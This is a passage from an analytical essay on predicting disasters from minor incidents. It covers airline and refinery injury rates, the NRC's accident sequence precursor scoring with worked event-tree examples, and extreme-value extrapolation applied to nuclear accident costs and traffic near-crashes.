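The study also found that the long-established national carriers had 15 fatal accidents from 1987 to 1996, which gave no significant evidence that any carrier was more dangerous than another. USAir passengers faced about five times the risk of passengers on the other carriers in that decade, but only about a fifth of the others' risk in the decade before. If the carriers were about equally safe, there was no difference in danger for incident rates to track, so even a perfect warning sign would have shown no correlation.

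A comparison over time avoids this problem. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major US carriers, while the risk to passengers fell by two thirds. Anyone using the incident rate as a direct measure of danger would have concluded that flying was becoming more dangerous. Fuller reporting could explain some of the rise, and airlines may also have learned from their near misses.

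### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The level gauge measured only about the bottom 10 feet, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed, passed through the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack into the open air. The vapour ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

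The refinery's injury rate was low. Three workers had died there in 2004, but a recordable injury rate counts a death the same as any other recordable injury. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refinery processes were safe. The US Chemical Safety Board found much better evidence of the danger in the unit's history. The unit's vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents, and liquid had risen too high in the tower during most startups. Managers had not properly investigated these events.

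On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. Executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work.

Oil and gas had already entered Deepwater Horizon's well on March 8, 2010, and the crew had taken about half an hour to notice. An incident more like the blowout happened on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, in December 2009. The crew there tested the barrier that sealed the well, decided it was sound, and began replacing the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater. The barrier failed, and mud poured onto the rig before they could close the well. Four months later, Deepwater Horizon's crew misread the same type of test and made much the same mistake. Nobody was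 hurt in either of the earlier events, so neither appeared in the injury figures. Transocean later called 2010 its best year ever for safety, based on its incident rates.

Preventing injuries and controlling a dangerous process are largely different jobs. A company can get its workers to hold the handrail and wear gloves without finding out whether the gauge on a tower works. Still, two disasters are not enough to show that injury rates are useless on average, because nobody has similarly studied plants with equally low rates that did not explode.

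### Counting leaks and demands

The remedy that came out of Texas City was to count failures of the process itself. The Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, to help develop a standard, which the institute published in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It asks companies to count two main types of event:

- A loss of containment is an unplanned release from a tank, pipe or other vessel. Companies count large and small releases separately.
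- A demand on a safety system is an occasion when a safeguard has to act or a process passes a safe limit. A relief valve opening is one example.

The standard also covers weaknesses such as overdue inspections. It arranges all these measures in a triangle like Heinrich's, but its layers have a clearer physical connection because a large release has to get past the same safeguards that stopped the small ones.

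At Texas City, the eight releases were losses of containment and the high levels in the tower were demands. The demands were probably more useful for spotting a trend, because they happened at most startups. The Chemical Safety Board found the eight releases in roughly a decade of records. That is less than one a year, so a doubling of the rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

A count of demands can still miss a shared cause of failure, such as the maintenance job that closed both valves at Three Mile Island. A plant could also reduce its count by raising the level at which a safeguard acts, which would make the plant less safe.

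Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, propose a similar change for ordinary workplace accidents. They start from a finding that the severity of an injury depends on physical energy. Hazards below 500 joules mostly cause first-aid injuries, while those above 1,500 joules are most likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A person weighing 75 kilograms who falls two metres hits the ground with about 1,500 joules.

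An inspector lists the high-energy hazards at a site and checks whether each has a control that still works if a worker makes a mistake. A physical barrier can qualify, but a warning sign or training course cannot. In the article's example, a crew lifting a shelter over a pipe faced nine such hazards and had proper controls for five, a score of 56%. Managers get a score from every visit, even if nobody has been hurt for years. Showing that low scores predict deaths would still require data on enough deaths to test the relationship.

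### When minor events are a guide to major ones

The number of minor incidents tracks the number of disasters best when the incidents lie on the same causal path as the disasters. A simple check is whether an incident could have become a disaster if one or two more things had gone wrong. A rock fall in an empty tunnel could have, and so could the DC-10 door that blew out over Windsor. A cut finger at a refinery fails this check because it could not have led to an explosion.

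Careless management must sometimes cause both cut fingers and explosions, so cut fingers can be a sign of explosion risk without leading to explosions. This could be a defence of the triangle, but it depends on managers being equally careless about everything, and those at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon were not.

The mix of hazards must also stay constant. Imagine a large building company whose workers suffer 900 injuries a year from trips and cuts, which almost never kill, and 100 from falls from a height, with one death for every 100 such injuries. The company then runs a successful campaign against trips and cuts while taking on twice as much work on tall buildings:

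| | Injuries before | Deaths before | Injuries after | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips and cuts | 900 | 0.01 | 450 | 0.005 |
| Falls from a height | 100 | 1 | 200 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.01 | 650 | 2.005 |

Total injuries drop by 35% while expected deaths almost double. A manager who counted only falls from a height would have seen that count double along with the expected deaths from falls, as long as one in 100 falls was still fatal.

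## Turning near misses into a probability of disaster

The building company could assign every fall from a height the same 1 in 100 chance of killing someone, because it had enough falls to work out an average. Nuclear plants have had too few meltdowns for that, and their near misses range from a faulty pump to a fire that disables most of the safety systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore calculates separately, for each serious event, the chance that it would have gone on to damage the reactor core, given what had already failed. This is a conditional probability of catastrophe. The NRC calculates it through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which dates from 1979.

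### From event report to score

American nuclear plants must report certain faults and shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory read these reports, roughly 100 to 200 a year, and look for events such as a loss of grid power, the failure of a safety system or a shutdown with complications. They can also select any other event that they judge, from experience, could have led to core damage. About 85% of reports receive no further analysis, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

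An analyst then studies each remaining event and quickly rules some out, for instance because the faulty equipment could still have done its job. For the rest, the analyst uses a computer model of the plant where the event happened, built from event trees. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as the loss of grid power, and splits at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure. Every route through the tree ends with either a safe reactor or core damage.

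The analyst changes the model to match what happened. The revised model treats any safeguard that had failed as failed, but safeguards that worked keep their usual chance of failing, since they might have failed on another day. The analyst also searches up to a year of the plant's other reports for faults that overlapped with this one, because two faults at once can be far more dangerous than the same two a month apart. A second analyst checks the result, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

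### Losing the grid with one diesel out

Suppose a nuclear plant has two emergency diesel generators, and one is out for maintenance when a storm cuts the plant off from the grid. The reactor shuts down, but its core still needs cooling. If the second diesel starts, it can power the cooling pumps. If it doesn't, the plant still has one pump driven by steam from the reactor, which batteries can control for eight hours. Without that pump, the crew has about an hour to restore power.

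In this invented plant, the second diesel fails 4% of the time and the steam-driven pump 5%. The crew fails to restore power within eight hours in 10% of cases, and within one hour in 50%. Multiplying along each route gives:

| Second diesel | Steam-driven pump | Power back in time? | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.96 |
| Fails | Works | Yes, within 8 hours | Safe | 0.04 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.0342 |
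| Fails | Works | No | Core damage | 0.04 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0038 |
| Fails | Fails | Yes, within 1 hour | Safe | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.001 |
| Fails | Fails | No | Core damage | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.001 |

Two routes end in core damage, with a combined probability of 0.0048, or about 1 in 210. The NRC lists a similar probability, 5 in 1,000, for a real event at the St. Lucie plant in Florida. On May 14, 1978, the plant lost grid power during refuelling while one diesel was out for maintenance, but the other diesel started.

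If both diesels had been available when the storm hit, both would have had to fail, and the chance would have been 25 times lower, about 1 in 5,200. If one in ten failures of the first diesel also disabled the second, the chance would have been about 1 in 1,500. Analysts therefore need data on shared failures as well as single ones. Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton (2003) studied shared failures of emergency diesels at American plants from 1980 to 2000.

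### Initiating events and degraded conditions

The storm is an initiating event, a disturbance that requires the safeguards to act. The NRC also scores degraded conditions, in which a safeguard was unavailable but nothing happened that required it.

Suppose the grid holds, but a monthly test shows that one diesel could not have run at any time in the past 30 days. If the plant loses grid power once in 25 years on average, the chance of losing it in those 30 days was about 1 in 300. The analyst multiplies this by 0.0048 and subtracts the small risk the plant would have faced with both diesels working. The added risk is about 15 in a million, about 300 times lower than when the storm came. If the diesel had been out for only two days, the added risk would have been about 1 in a million.

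The NRC counts a degraded condition as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. An initiating event must meet that threshold and also score higher than a complete, unrecoverable loss of either the plant's normal feedwater or the condenser that normally carries away its heat. The NRC added this second requirement in 1988 to exclude routine shutdowns.

Because the threshold differs between plants, a less dangerous event can count as a precursor while a more dangerous one does not. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana that scored 6 in a million. The fire did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at South Texas counted, although it scored only 4 in a million.

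### Two events with most of the risk

In 2024, 165 reports yielded 24 candidates and nine precursors. Inspectors found a tenth, a diesel failure at Waterford for which the plant had issued no report. At least six of the ten involved faults in diesel generators or their supporting equipment.

There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began, with no significant trend overall. A year earlier, the NRC had reported a significant fall for 2014 to 2023, with a p-value of 0.01. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least that strong if the true rate were constant.) Moving the window forward a year and updating some counts raised the p-value to 0.6.

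Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, carried about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of them accounted for about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. Preventing 36 of the smaller events would have cut the count by almost half but the total risk by only about 17%. Preventing one of the two large events would have cut the total risk by roughly a third, while lowering the count only from 74 to 73. A regulator who rewarded plants for lowering the count would therefore encourage them to work on the wrong events.

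However, the weighted total is much noisier than a count of the 74 events, because it rests mostly on two of them. If those two were equally serious, and the other 72 were equal to one another, the total would be only about as steady as a count of five. Hunter finds no significant trend in the total either, but even a large change in the hazard might not have shown up. Hunter also takes the absence of rising trends as a sign that the industry's efforts to manage risk are working, which may be true, but figures this noisy are weak evidence for it.

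The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on June 16, 2026. According to a notice in that day's Federal Register (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence". Those criteria cover all significant precursors, which the NRC defines as those scoring 1 in 1,000 or more, so there were apparently none that year. The NRC lists twelve significant precursors in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and one since, the damaged reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, which scored 6 in 1,000. Some of this decline may be due to better models, because the NRC believes the simpler calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some scores.

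### The 1982 estimate and the dispute over it

In 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC's main estimate of the risk from nuclear plants, recommended applying the same kind of analysis to actual events. Work on the program based on this idea began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on June 15, 1979, eleven weeks after the accident.

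Minarick and Kukielka (1982) published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, studied 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, of which 52 scored at least 1 in 1,000. They used general event trees, adapted to each plant as far as possible. They also made a rough allowance for repairs, counting a failed system as a tenth of a failure if the crew could easily fix it from the control room and as half a failure if someone had to go to the equipment.

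Minarick and Kukielka then combined the scores into an industry-wide estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 70 reactors would have one case every three to eight years. Three events made large contributions. Three Mile Island accounted for about half the total. The second was a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which started when an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle ignited the cables that controlled the safety systems. The NRC scores the fire at 0.4. The third was at Rancho Seco in California in 1978, where a power supply failed, instruments gave false readings and the steam generator boiled dry. Its score is 0.3.

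The estimate was far higher than most risk studies had suggested, and the industry objected. Its safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. Minogue (1983) gives the institute's reasons in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program*. The institute thought that the event trees left out useful equipment, that some of the failures were irrelevant, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. It also allowed for safety improvements made after Three Mile Island, and added reactor-years up to 1982 without the precursors from those years. That last step is hard to defend, because it would lower the estimated rate even if reactors had become no safer.

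The factor of thirty also fits poorly with the Three Mile Island accident. If the true frequency had been a thirtieth of the estimate, the chance of at least one such accident in the roughly 400 reactor-years before it would have been only 2% to 6%. The institute's figure is easier to defend as a forecast for plants whose operators had learned from the accident, whereas Minarick and Kukielka were describing the plants of the 1970s.

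After the reviews, the contractors lowered their estimate slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The average from published risk studies was about 0.3. Minogue, who directed research at the NRC, argued that the two figures were "not inconsistent" if one left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, because plants had since fixed the causes. But leaving out the three worst events would lower the estimate whether or not the repairs worked.

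New events from 1980 and 1981 were a fairer test, and the preliminary results gave about 0.25 per 1,000 reactor-years, close to the risk studies' estimates. However, only eight precursors from those years scored above 1 in 1,000, and part of the drop came from changes in method. The final study, by Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), describes 58 precursors from the same two years and uses methods revised in response to comments on the first report.

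Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) worked at Science Applications, the firm that employed Minarick and Kukielka, but on a separate team. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, they judged the scores reasonable for ranking events but not reliable as an absolute frequency of core damage. Minogue largely agreed, and listed finding the important events as the program's most dependable use. His reason is persuasive. Results further along an event tree come more from calculation and less from observation, and core damage is at the very end of the tree.

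### Counting the same danger twice

Adding up the scores can count the same danger more than once. In the invented plant, core damage of this kind happens only if the grid fails while both diesels are unavailable. If each diesel's 4% failure rate comes entirely from time spent out of order, the true frequency of core damage is about 7.7 per million years of operation.

An analyst who scores every loss of the grid, using the usual failure rates for the diesels, will get a long-run total of 7.7 per million years, which is already the full accident rate. Scoring every period when the first diesel was out of order adds about another 7.7, and doing the same for the second diesel adds about 7.7 more. The combined total is about three times too high because it counts the same accident once for each of the three failures.

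This is a serious problem for estimating absolute risk, but not for ranking, since each score is still correct by itself. It also matters less when the NRC compares one year's total with another's, as long as the mix of events stays similar.

Double counting can also occur within a single score. The NRC's plant models already include a 1.48% chance that a diesel is out for maintenance, which comes to about 32 hours in three months. If one diesel was broken for three months and the other was in maintenance for 15 hours of that time, the model already accounts for the overlap. If the overlap was much longer, the analyst splits the period into time with one diesel out and time with both out, and scores each part separately.

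### Paths missing from the tree

An event tree, like the definition of a precursor, covers only known paths, so Perrow's system accidents are the hardest to score with this method.

The 1977 event at Davis-Besse closely resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island, yet it appears near the bottom of the 52 significant precursors in Minogue's memo. The NRC scores it at 1 in 1,000, compared with 400 in 1,000 for the Browns Ferry fire. Davis-Besse was running at low power that day, which may explain part of the difference. But Minogue also says that risk models of the time dealt poorly with operators who take a wrong action, as operators did at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

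Even so, the method would have been useful, because 52 events out of 19,400 reports are few enough for engineers to study every one, whatever the order. The short list would have largely solved the problem Perrow described, of one vital report lost among thousands. Basin and colleagues suggested that each plant go further and review all 529 events from the first screening, because an event that was harmless at one plant might be dangerous at another with different equipment.

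Precursors can also reveal paths missing from the tree. At Rancho Seco, cold water chilled the reactor vessel while it was still under pressure, a combination that can crack the steel. Minogue thought this was arguably a new class of accident that risk studies had not covered, and the NRC had begun research on it.

### Scores that depend on the model

Minogue hoped that precursors would test the industry's risk models, but analysts use such models to score the precursors. If a model underestimates the chance that steam-driven pumps will fail, every score that involves one will be too low, and the total may match the model's estimate only because both contain the same error.

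The test is only partly circular, because the data on initiating events and equipment failures come from real plants. Many of Minarick and Kukielka's figures for these were within a factor of ten of those in the Reactor Safety Study. This is somewhat reassuring about the early branches of the tree, but an error of a factor of ten at each of two branches could make the final answer wrong by a factor of a hundred.

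A more direct check is to compare the scores with actual meltdowns. The scores of the NRC's significant precursors from 1969 to 1979 add up to about 1.0. The list leaves out Three Mile Island because its core was actually damaged. If the scores were right, about one accident with core damage would be expected in those years, and there was one, Three Mile Island. But a single accident would also be unsurprising if the scores were three times too high or three times too low, and the analysts already knew about the accident when they set the scores.

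### Learning from the safeguards that worked

A near miss is evidence of success as well as failure, because something stopped it from becoming a disaster. Adding up conditional probabilities ignores this. Bayesian methods, which start with an estimate and revise it as evidence arrives, can account for both. From around 1990, Vicki Bier developed such methods for precursor data. In the same period, Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens, in the Netherlands, examined how to adapt precursor analysis to chemical plants.

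This example shows how a Bayesian estimate can rise or fall. Suppose engineers expect a disturbance once every ten years, and give that expectation the same weight as ten years of data with one event. They expect the only safeguard to fail 10% of the time, and give that expectation the same weight as ten trials with one failure. Their starting estimate is one catastrophe per 100 years (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year).

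A single near miss can raise or lower the estimated hazard, depending on how long the plant has been observed. If the first disturbance comes within two years and the safeguard works, the totals become two events in 12 years and one failure in 11 trials, and the estimate rises to 0.015 a year. If that is the only near miss in 20 years, the totals are two events in 30 years and one failure in 11 trials, and the estimate falls to 0.006 a year.

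The weakness of this approach is that the starting estimate has a large effect when events are few. Engineers who started out very confident in the safeguard would need to see several failures before they changed their minds.

### What other fields would need

Precursor scoring works as well as it does in the nuclear industry because reactors of similar design have run for decades and regulators know a good deal about them. Engineers can therefore draw event trees of the main paths to core damage in advance. A field without such trees could still collect alarming events, but it could not place them on a path to disaster. This makes it hard to grade AI incidents the same way.

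The method also needs a failure rate for each safeguard, so plants must record how often it had to work as well as how often it failed. Idaho National Laboratory has this information for emergency power at 93 American reactors from 1998 to 2024, including hours of running time. The rates must describe the equipment now in use. Basin and colleagues warn that a score may no longer apply once a plant changes its design, procedures or training.

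Finally, reporting has to be compulsory, or the industry's score will depend on who chooses to report. Even under the NRC's rules, when a safety system has several parallel sets of equipment, a plant does not usually have to report the failure of just one, so analysts can miss faults that overlapped. They try to find these by reading inspection reports and talking to NRC staff who know the plant.

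## Estimating extreme losses from moderate ones

A second way to estimate the chance of a disaster needs no model of the system, so it can be used in the many fields that have no event trees. An analyst collects the sizes of past losses, fits a curve to the larger ones, and extends it beyond the largest loss on record. Hydrologists and insurers have long done this for floods and claims, and researchers have tried it on power blackouts and on rare behaviour by AI models. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), the method assumes that the process behaves smoothly enough to be extrapolated to levels nobody has observed. Moderate losses can therefore warn of extreme ones only if both come from the same process.

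### Two formulas for the tail

The simplest curve is the power law, also known as the Pareto distribution. It gives the chance that a loss X, already above some threshold *u*, exceeds a larger size *x*:

P(X > x) = (x / u)^(−α)

The tail exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, a loss above the threshold has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding ten times the threshold and a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding a hundred times the threshold. A small α means a heavy tail, in which very large losses are rare but account for much of the total. When α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite in theory, so the average of recorded losses never settles as the record grows, because a new loss eventually outweighs most of the earlier ones.

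Researchers often estimate the exponent α by drawing a straight line through a histogram on logarithmic axes. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) instead recommends maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the observed losses most probable. For *n* losses above a threshold *u*, the estimate is *n* divided by the sum of ln(*x*/*u*) over those losses, where *x* is the size of each loss. Its standard error is about α/√*n*.

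The generalized Pareto distribution is more flexible. It describes the excess Y, the amount by which a value passes the threshold:

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here *y* is an excess, σ (sigma) is a scale that reflects the typical size of an excess, and ξ (xi) is the shape. A positive shape gives a heavy tail with exponent 1/ξ. When the shape is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and large excesses become rare much faster. A negative shape means that values have a maximum, σ/|ξ| above the threshold. Statisticians favour the formula because excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow it for a very wide range of processes. The threshold is hard to choose because a low one includes ordinary events that follow a different pattern, while a high one leaves few events to fit.

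### Fifty events and a thousandfold loss

Suppose a company has 50 losses above its threshold and estimates a tail exponent of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√50, or about 0.17, so the 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 0.87 to 1.53. That looks fairly precise, but the exponent is a power, and small errors in it grow with distance:

| Tail exponent | Chance of exceeding 10 times the threshold | Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold |
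|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 400 |
| 1.2 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1.53 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 40,000 |

The largest of 50 losses above the threshold would typically be about 30 times the threshold. At 10 times the threshold, which is within the data, the high and low estimates of the chance of a larger loss differ by a factor of less than five. At 1,000 times, they differ by a factor of a hundred. Four times as many events would halve the standard error, but the chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds 1,000 times the threshold could still be anywhere from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 12,500.

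This all assumes that the losses follow a power law. Fifty events are often too few to tell whether they do, because other distributions may fit those events about as well but give different estimates for larger losses.

### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used this method to estimate the risk from nuclear power in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). Their summary paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), covers 216 events from 1952 to 2014 at reactors, uranium mills, fuel plants and waste sites. They searched news reports, official filings and academic papers for events that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, then put a cost on each, including clean-up, evacuation, lost output and $6 million per death. For the statistics, they relied on the 104 events that cost at least $20 million, since smaller ones often go unreported.

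The rate of costly nuclear events has fallen since the 1970s. It dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. The median cost also fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island, although fuller reporting of small events may explain part of that. But costs since Three Mile Island have a very heavy tail, with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in the cost comparison.

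A rough calculation shows how the forecast works. With 388 reactors, a rate of 0.003 events per reactor per year means about 1.16 events a year above $20 million. Wheatley and colleagues put the cost of Fukushima at $166 billion, about 8,300 times that threshold. With an exponent of 0.55, about 1 event in 143 would be at least as costly, and there would be an even chance of one within 85 years. An exponent of 0.5 shortens this to 54 years, and 0.6 lengthens it to 134. Their fuller models, which don't account for safety improvements since Fukushima, give a similar range of 60 to 150 years.

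The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The 2015 draft of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* fits several curves to the costs from all years together. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, fits about as well as two power laws joined at $800 million. The lognormal curve implies that each event has about a 1 in 6,300 chance of causing a loss above $1 trillion, while the joined power laws imply about 1 in 2,200. A single power law implies about 1 in 100, but it fits visibly worse.

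Industry risk studies, which build estimates from event trees, had suggested much lower risks. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared one such estimate with an earlier set of 99 events and found that it understated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about a hundred. Specialists in these studies reply that most of them cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. That is a fair defence of the method, but an estimate of total risk must also include the accidents that the studies leave out.

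### Dragon kings

"Dragon king" is Sornette's term for an extreme event too large to belong to the same distribution as smaller events. The idea is that something amplifies an accident once it passes a certain point, for instance when one failure sets off a cascade of others. If so, a curve fitted to moderate accidents will underestimate the worst ones.

The main evidence comes from radiation releases, measured on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. The 2015 draft has only 15 events above 3.5. Eleven of them fit a power law, but Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union form a tight cluster between 7 and 8. A model with a separate group for the largest events fits significantly better (p = 0.04). The evidence from costs is weaker, because a different test of the three largest costs since 1980 gives p-values of around 0.1.

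*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but notes that its tests lose power on the 20 largest events, which do not follow a straight line. A p-value of 0.04 from 15 events is weak evidence, especially because the researchers chose their test after seeing the cluster. Also, one of the four accidents in the cluster, Kyshtym, happened at a plant that made material for nuclear weapons. In the draft's cost forecast, allowing for dragon kings raises the yearly chance of a Fukushima-sized loss from about 0.8% to 1.3%, which is a smaller effect than that of the uncertainty in the exponent.

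### Criticisms of the nuclear data

Two of the three researchers later criticised the data. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) describe a new collection of about 900 events, which they call "of much higher quality" than Sovacool's. More than 90% of the events have official sources, and an expert in nuclear technology reviewed the collection. Wheatley and colleagues also call it "improper and misleading" to count weapons and experimental sites among the accidents that damaged commercial reactor cores. The 15 costliest events in the 2015 draft include several at such sites, but most of these happened before 1980. Removing them would therefore weaken the case for the radiation cluster more than the case for a heavy tail in costs since Three Mile Island.

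The costs are also very uncertain. The 2015 draft put Chernobyl at $32 billion, while a list the University of Sussex published with the final results put it at $259 billion (Hakner, 2016, *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*). The same list puts a smaller accident at Chernobyl in 1982 at $1.1 billion, but the 2018 database puts it at $10 million to $100 million. Errors like these affect the exponent less than one might expect, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of each loss. With about 59 events since 1980, multiplying the cost of Chernobyl by eight would lower an exponent of 0.55 only to about 0.54.

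A more basic objection is that cost is a poor measure of danger. An earthquake at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007 cost at least $12.6 billion, mostly in lost electricity, although the plant withstood it well and the event was rated zero for safety significance. The new database puts the cost of the 1975 Browns Ferry fire at $32 billion to $54 billion, largely because other plants had to make changes afterwards. Most precursors cost very little, even those that came close to disaster.

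The better data still show a heavy tail. Chernobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island account for about 80% of the total cost of 870 civilian events. The evidence that a few accidents dominate the losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent or for dragon kings.

### Predicting crashes from near-crashes

Road traffic is the best place to test this kind of extrapolation because crashes happen often enough for researchers to check the predictions. Instead of costs, they measure how close two vehicles come to colliding. One measure is the time between one car leaving a spot and another car crossing it. A gap of zero is a crash, so an analyst can fit a curve to the shortest gaps and extend it to zero to estimate how often crashes happen. The estimate doesn't require crash records or an assumption that every junction has the same ratio of near-crashes to crashes.

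The estimated crash rate is very sensitive to the curve's shape parameter. Suppose an analyst counts gaps under 1.5 seconds as near-crashes and fits a generalized Pareto curve with a scale of 0.3 seconds. If the shape parameter is 0.1, about 1 in 58 near-crashes would be a crash. At zero, the rate falls to about 1 in 150, and at −0.1 to about 1 in 1,000. At −0.2, the curve ends exactly at the point of collision, so the predicted number of crashes is zero.

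In work they published in 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, tested a closely related model with the same kind of shape parameter. They filmed junctions with traffic lights in Indiana for eight hours each, and measured the gaps between cars on crossing paths. From this they predicted the number of daytime right-angle crashes in four years, which is about 2,200 times as long as they had watched. At the 12 junctions with enough short gaps to analyse, the results were:

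| Junction | Crashes in four years | Predicted crashes | 95% range of prediction | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97901 | 18 | 36 | 0 to 850 | 0.03 |
| 87909 | 7 | 10 | 0 to 657 | −0.05 |
| 97903 | 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 | −0.11 |
| 97905 | 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −0.45 |
| 87906 | 6 | 6 | 0 to 169 | −0.27 |
| 97911 | 4 | 0 | 0 to 253 | −0.46 |
| 87907 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −0.83 |
| 87915 | 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 44 | −0.17 |
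| 87905 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 291 | −0.33 |
| 87933 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 100 | −0.23 |
| 97920 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −0.35 |
| 87930 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 112 | −0.36 |

Songchitruksa and Tarko counted seven of the 12 predictions as consistent with the actual crashes, allowing for chance. Those seven seem to include two junctions that each had one crash and a prediction of zero. They also found a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual crashes after leaving out junction 97903, but much of this comes from the junction with 18 crashes. Leaving that one out too lowers the correlation to about 0.64. The typical error across the 11 junctions was 6.0 crashes. Guessing the average number of crashes for every junction would have given a typical error of 4.8, although that guess requires the crash records that the method is supposed to replace.

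Eight hours of observation was too short, but in simulations Songchitruksa and Tarko found that a few weeks would give predictions about as precise as three years of crash records. That would help a town find out sooner whether a new junction is dangerous. Later researchers have applied the approach to other kinds of crash. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches*, for example, tests two versions of it on 4,189 lane changes.

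Recent work uses simulated traffic instead of camera footage, so engineers can test a junction before it is built. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated five junctions in Leeds with a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They simulated one hour of traffic five times at each junction and fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the near-crashes. They predicted 4.25 crashes a year at one junction that had 2.67, and 0.24 at another that had 0.67.

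All five predictions fell within the 95% range for the actual crash rate when the researchers averaged separate fits for each run, but only three did when they combined the runs into one larger sample. The better result is still a modest success, because the junctions had so few crashes that the ranges were wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five ranges.

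### When extrapolation fails

Junction 97903 had 387 predicted crashes but only seven real ones. Many of its shortest gaps came from a different mechanism. Queues often backed up across the junction at busy times, so cars crept past one another with little time between them but little risk of a violent collision. Songchitruksa and Tarko removed the slowest fifth of these crossings, but the prediction was still far too high. Dragon kings would cause the opposite error. Their extra mechanism affects only the largest events, so the curve comes out too low.

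The Leeds simulator shows how different the two mechanisms can be. It was trained on many near-crashes but few if any crashes, and only its near-crashes were realistic enough to be useful. When Liu and colleagues counted crashes directly in the simulation, they got 47,304 a year at the junction that actually had 2.67, and none at three others.

Extrapolation can also fail when the fitted curve has an upper limit that is too low. At six of the Indiana junctions, the fitted shape parameter was −0.33 or lower, and the model predicted no crashes because the curve's upper limit fell short of a collision. Those junctions had 16 crashes in four years. This error is particularly dangerous in a warning system because the model rules out disasters that can happen.

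A power law with an exponent below 1 has an infinite average, but actual losses are limited by how much there is to destroy. The expected loss then depends heavily on where that limit is. In the 2015 nuclear draft, the average cost of an event is $1.5 billion if nothing can cost more than Fukushima, $5.4 billion if the limit is ten times higher, and $20.5 billion if it is a hundred times higher. The records contain no sign of a limit, so the analyst has to assume one.

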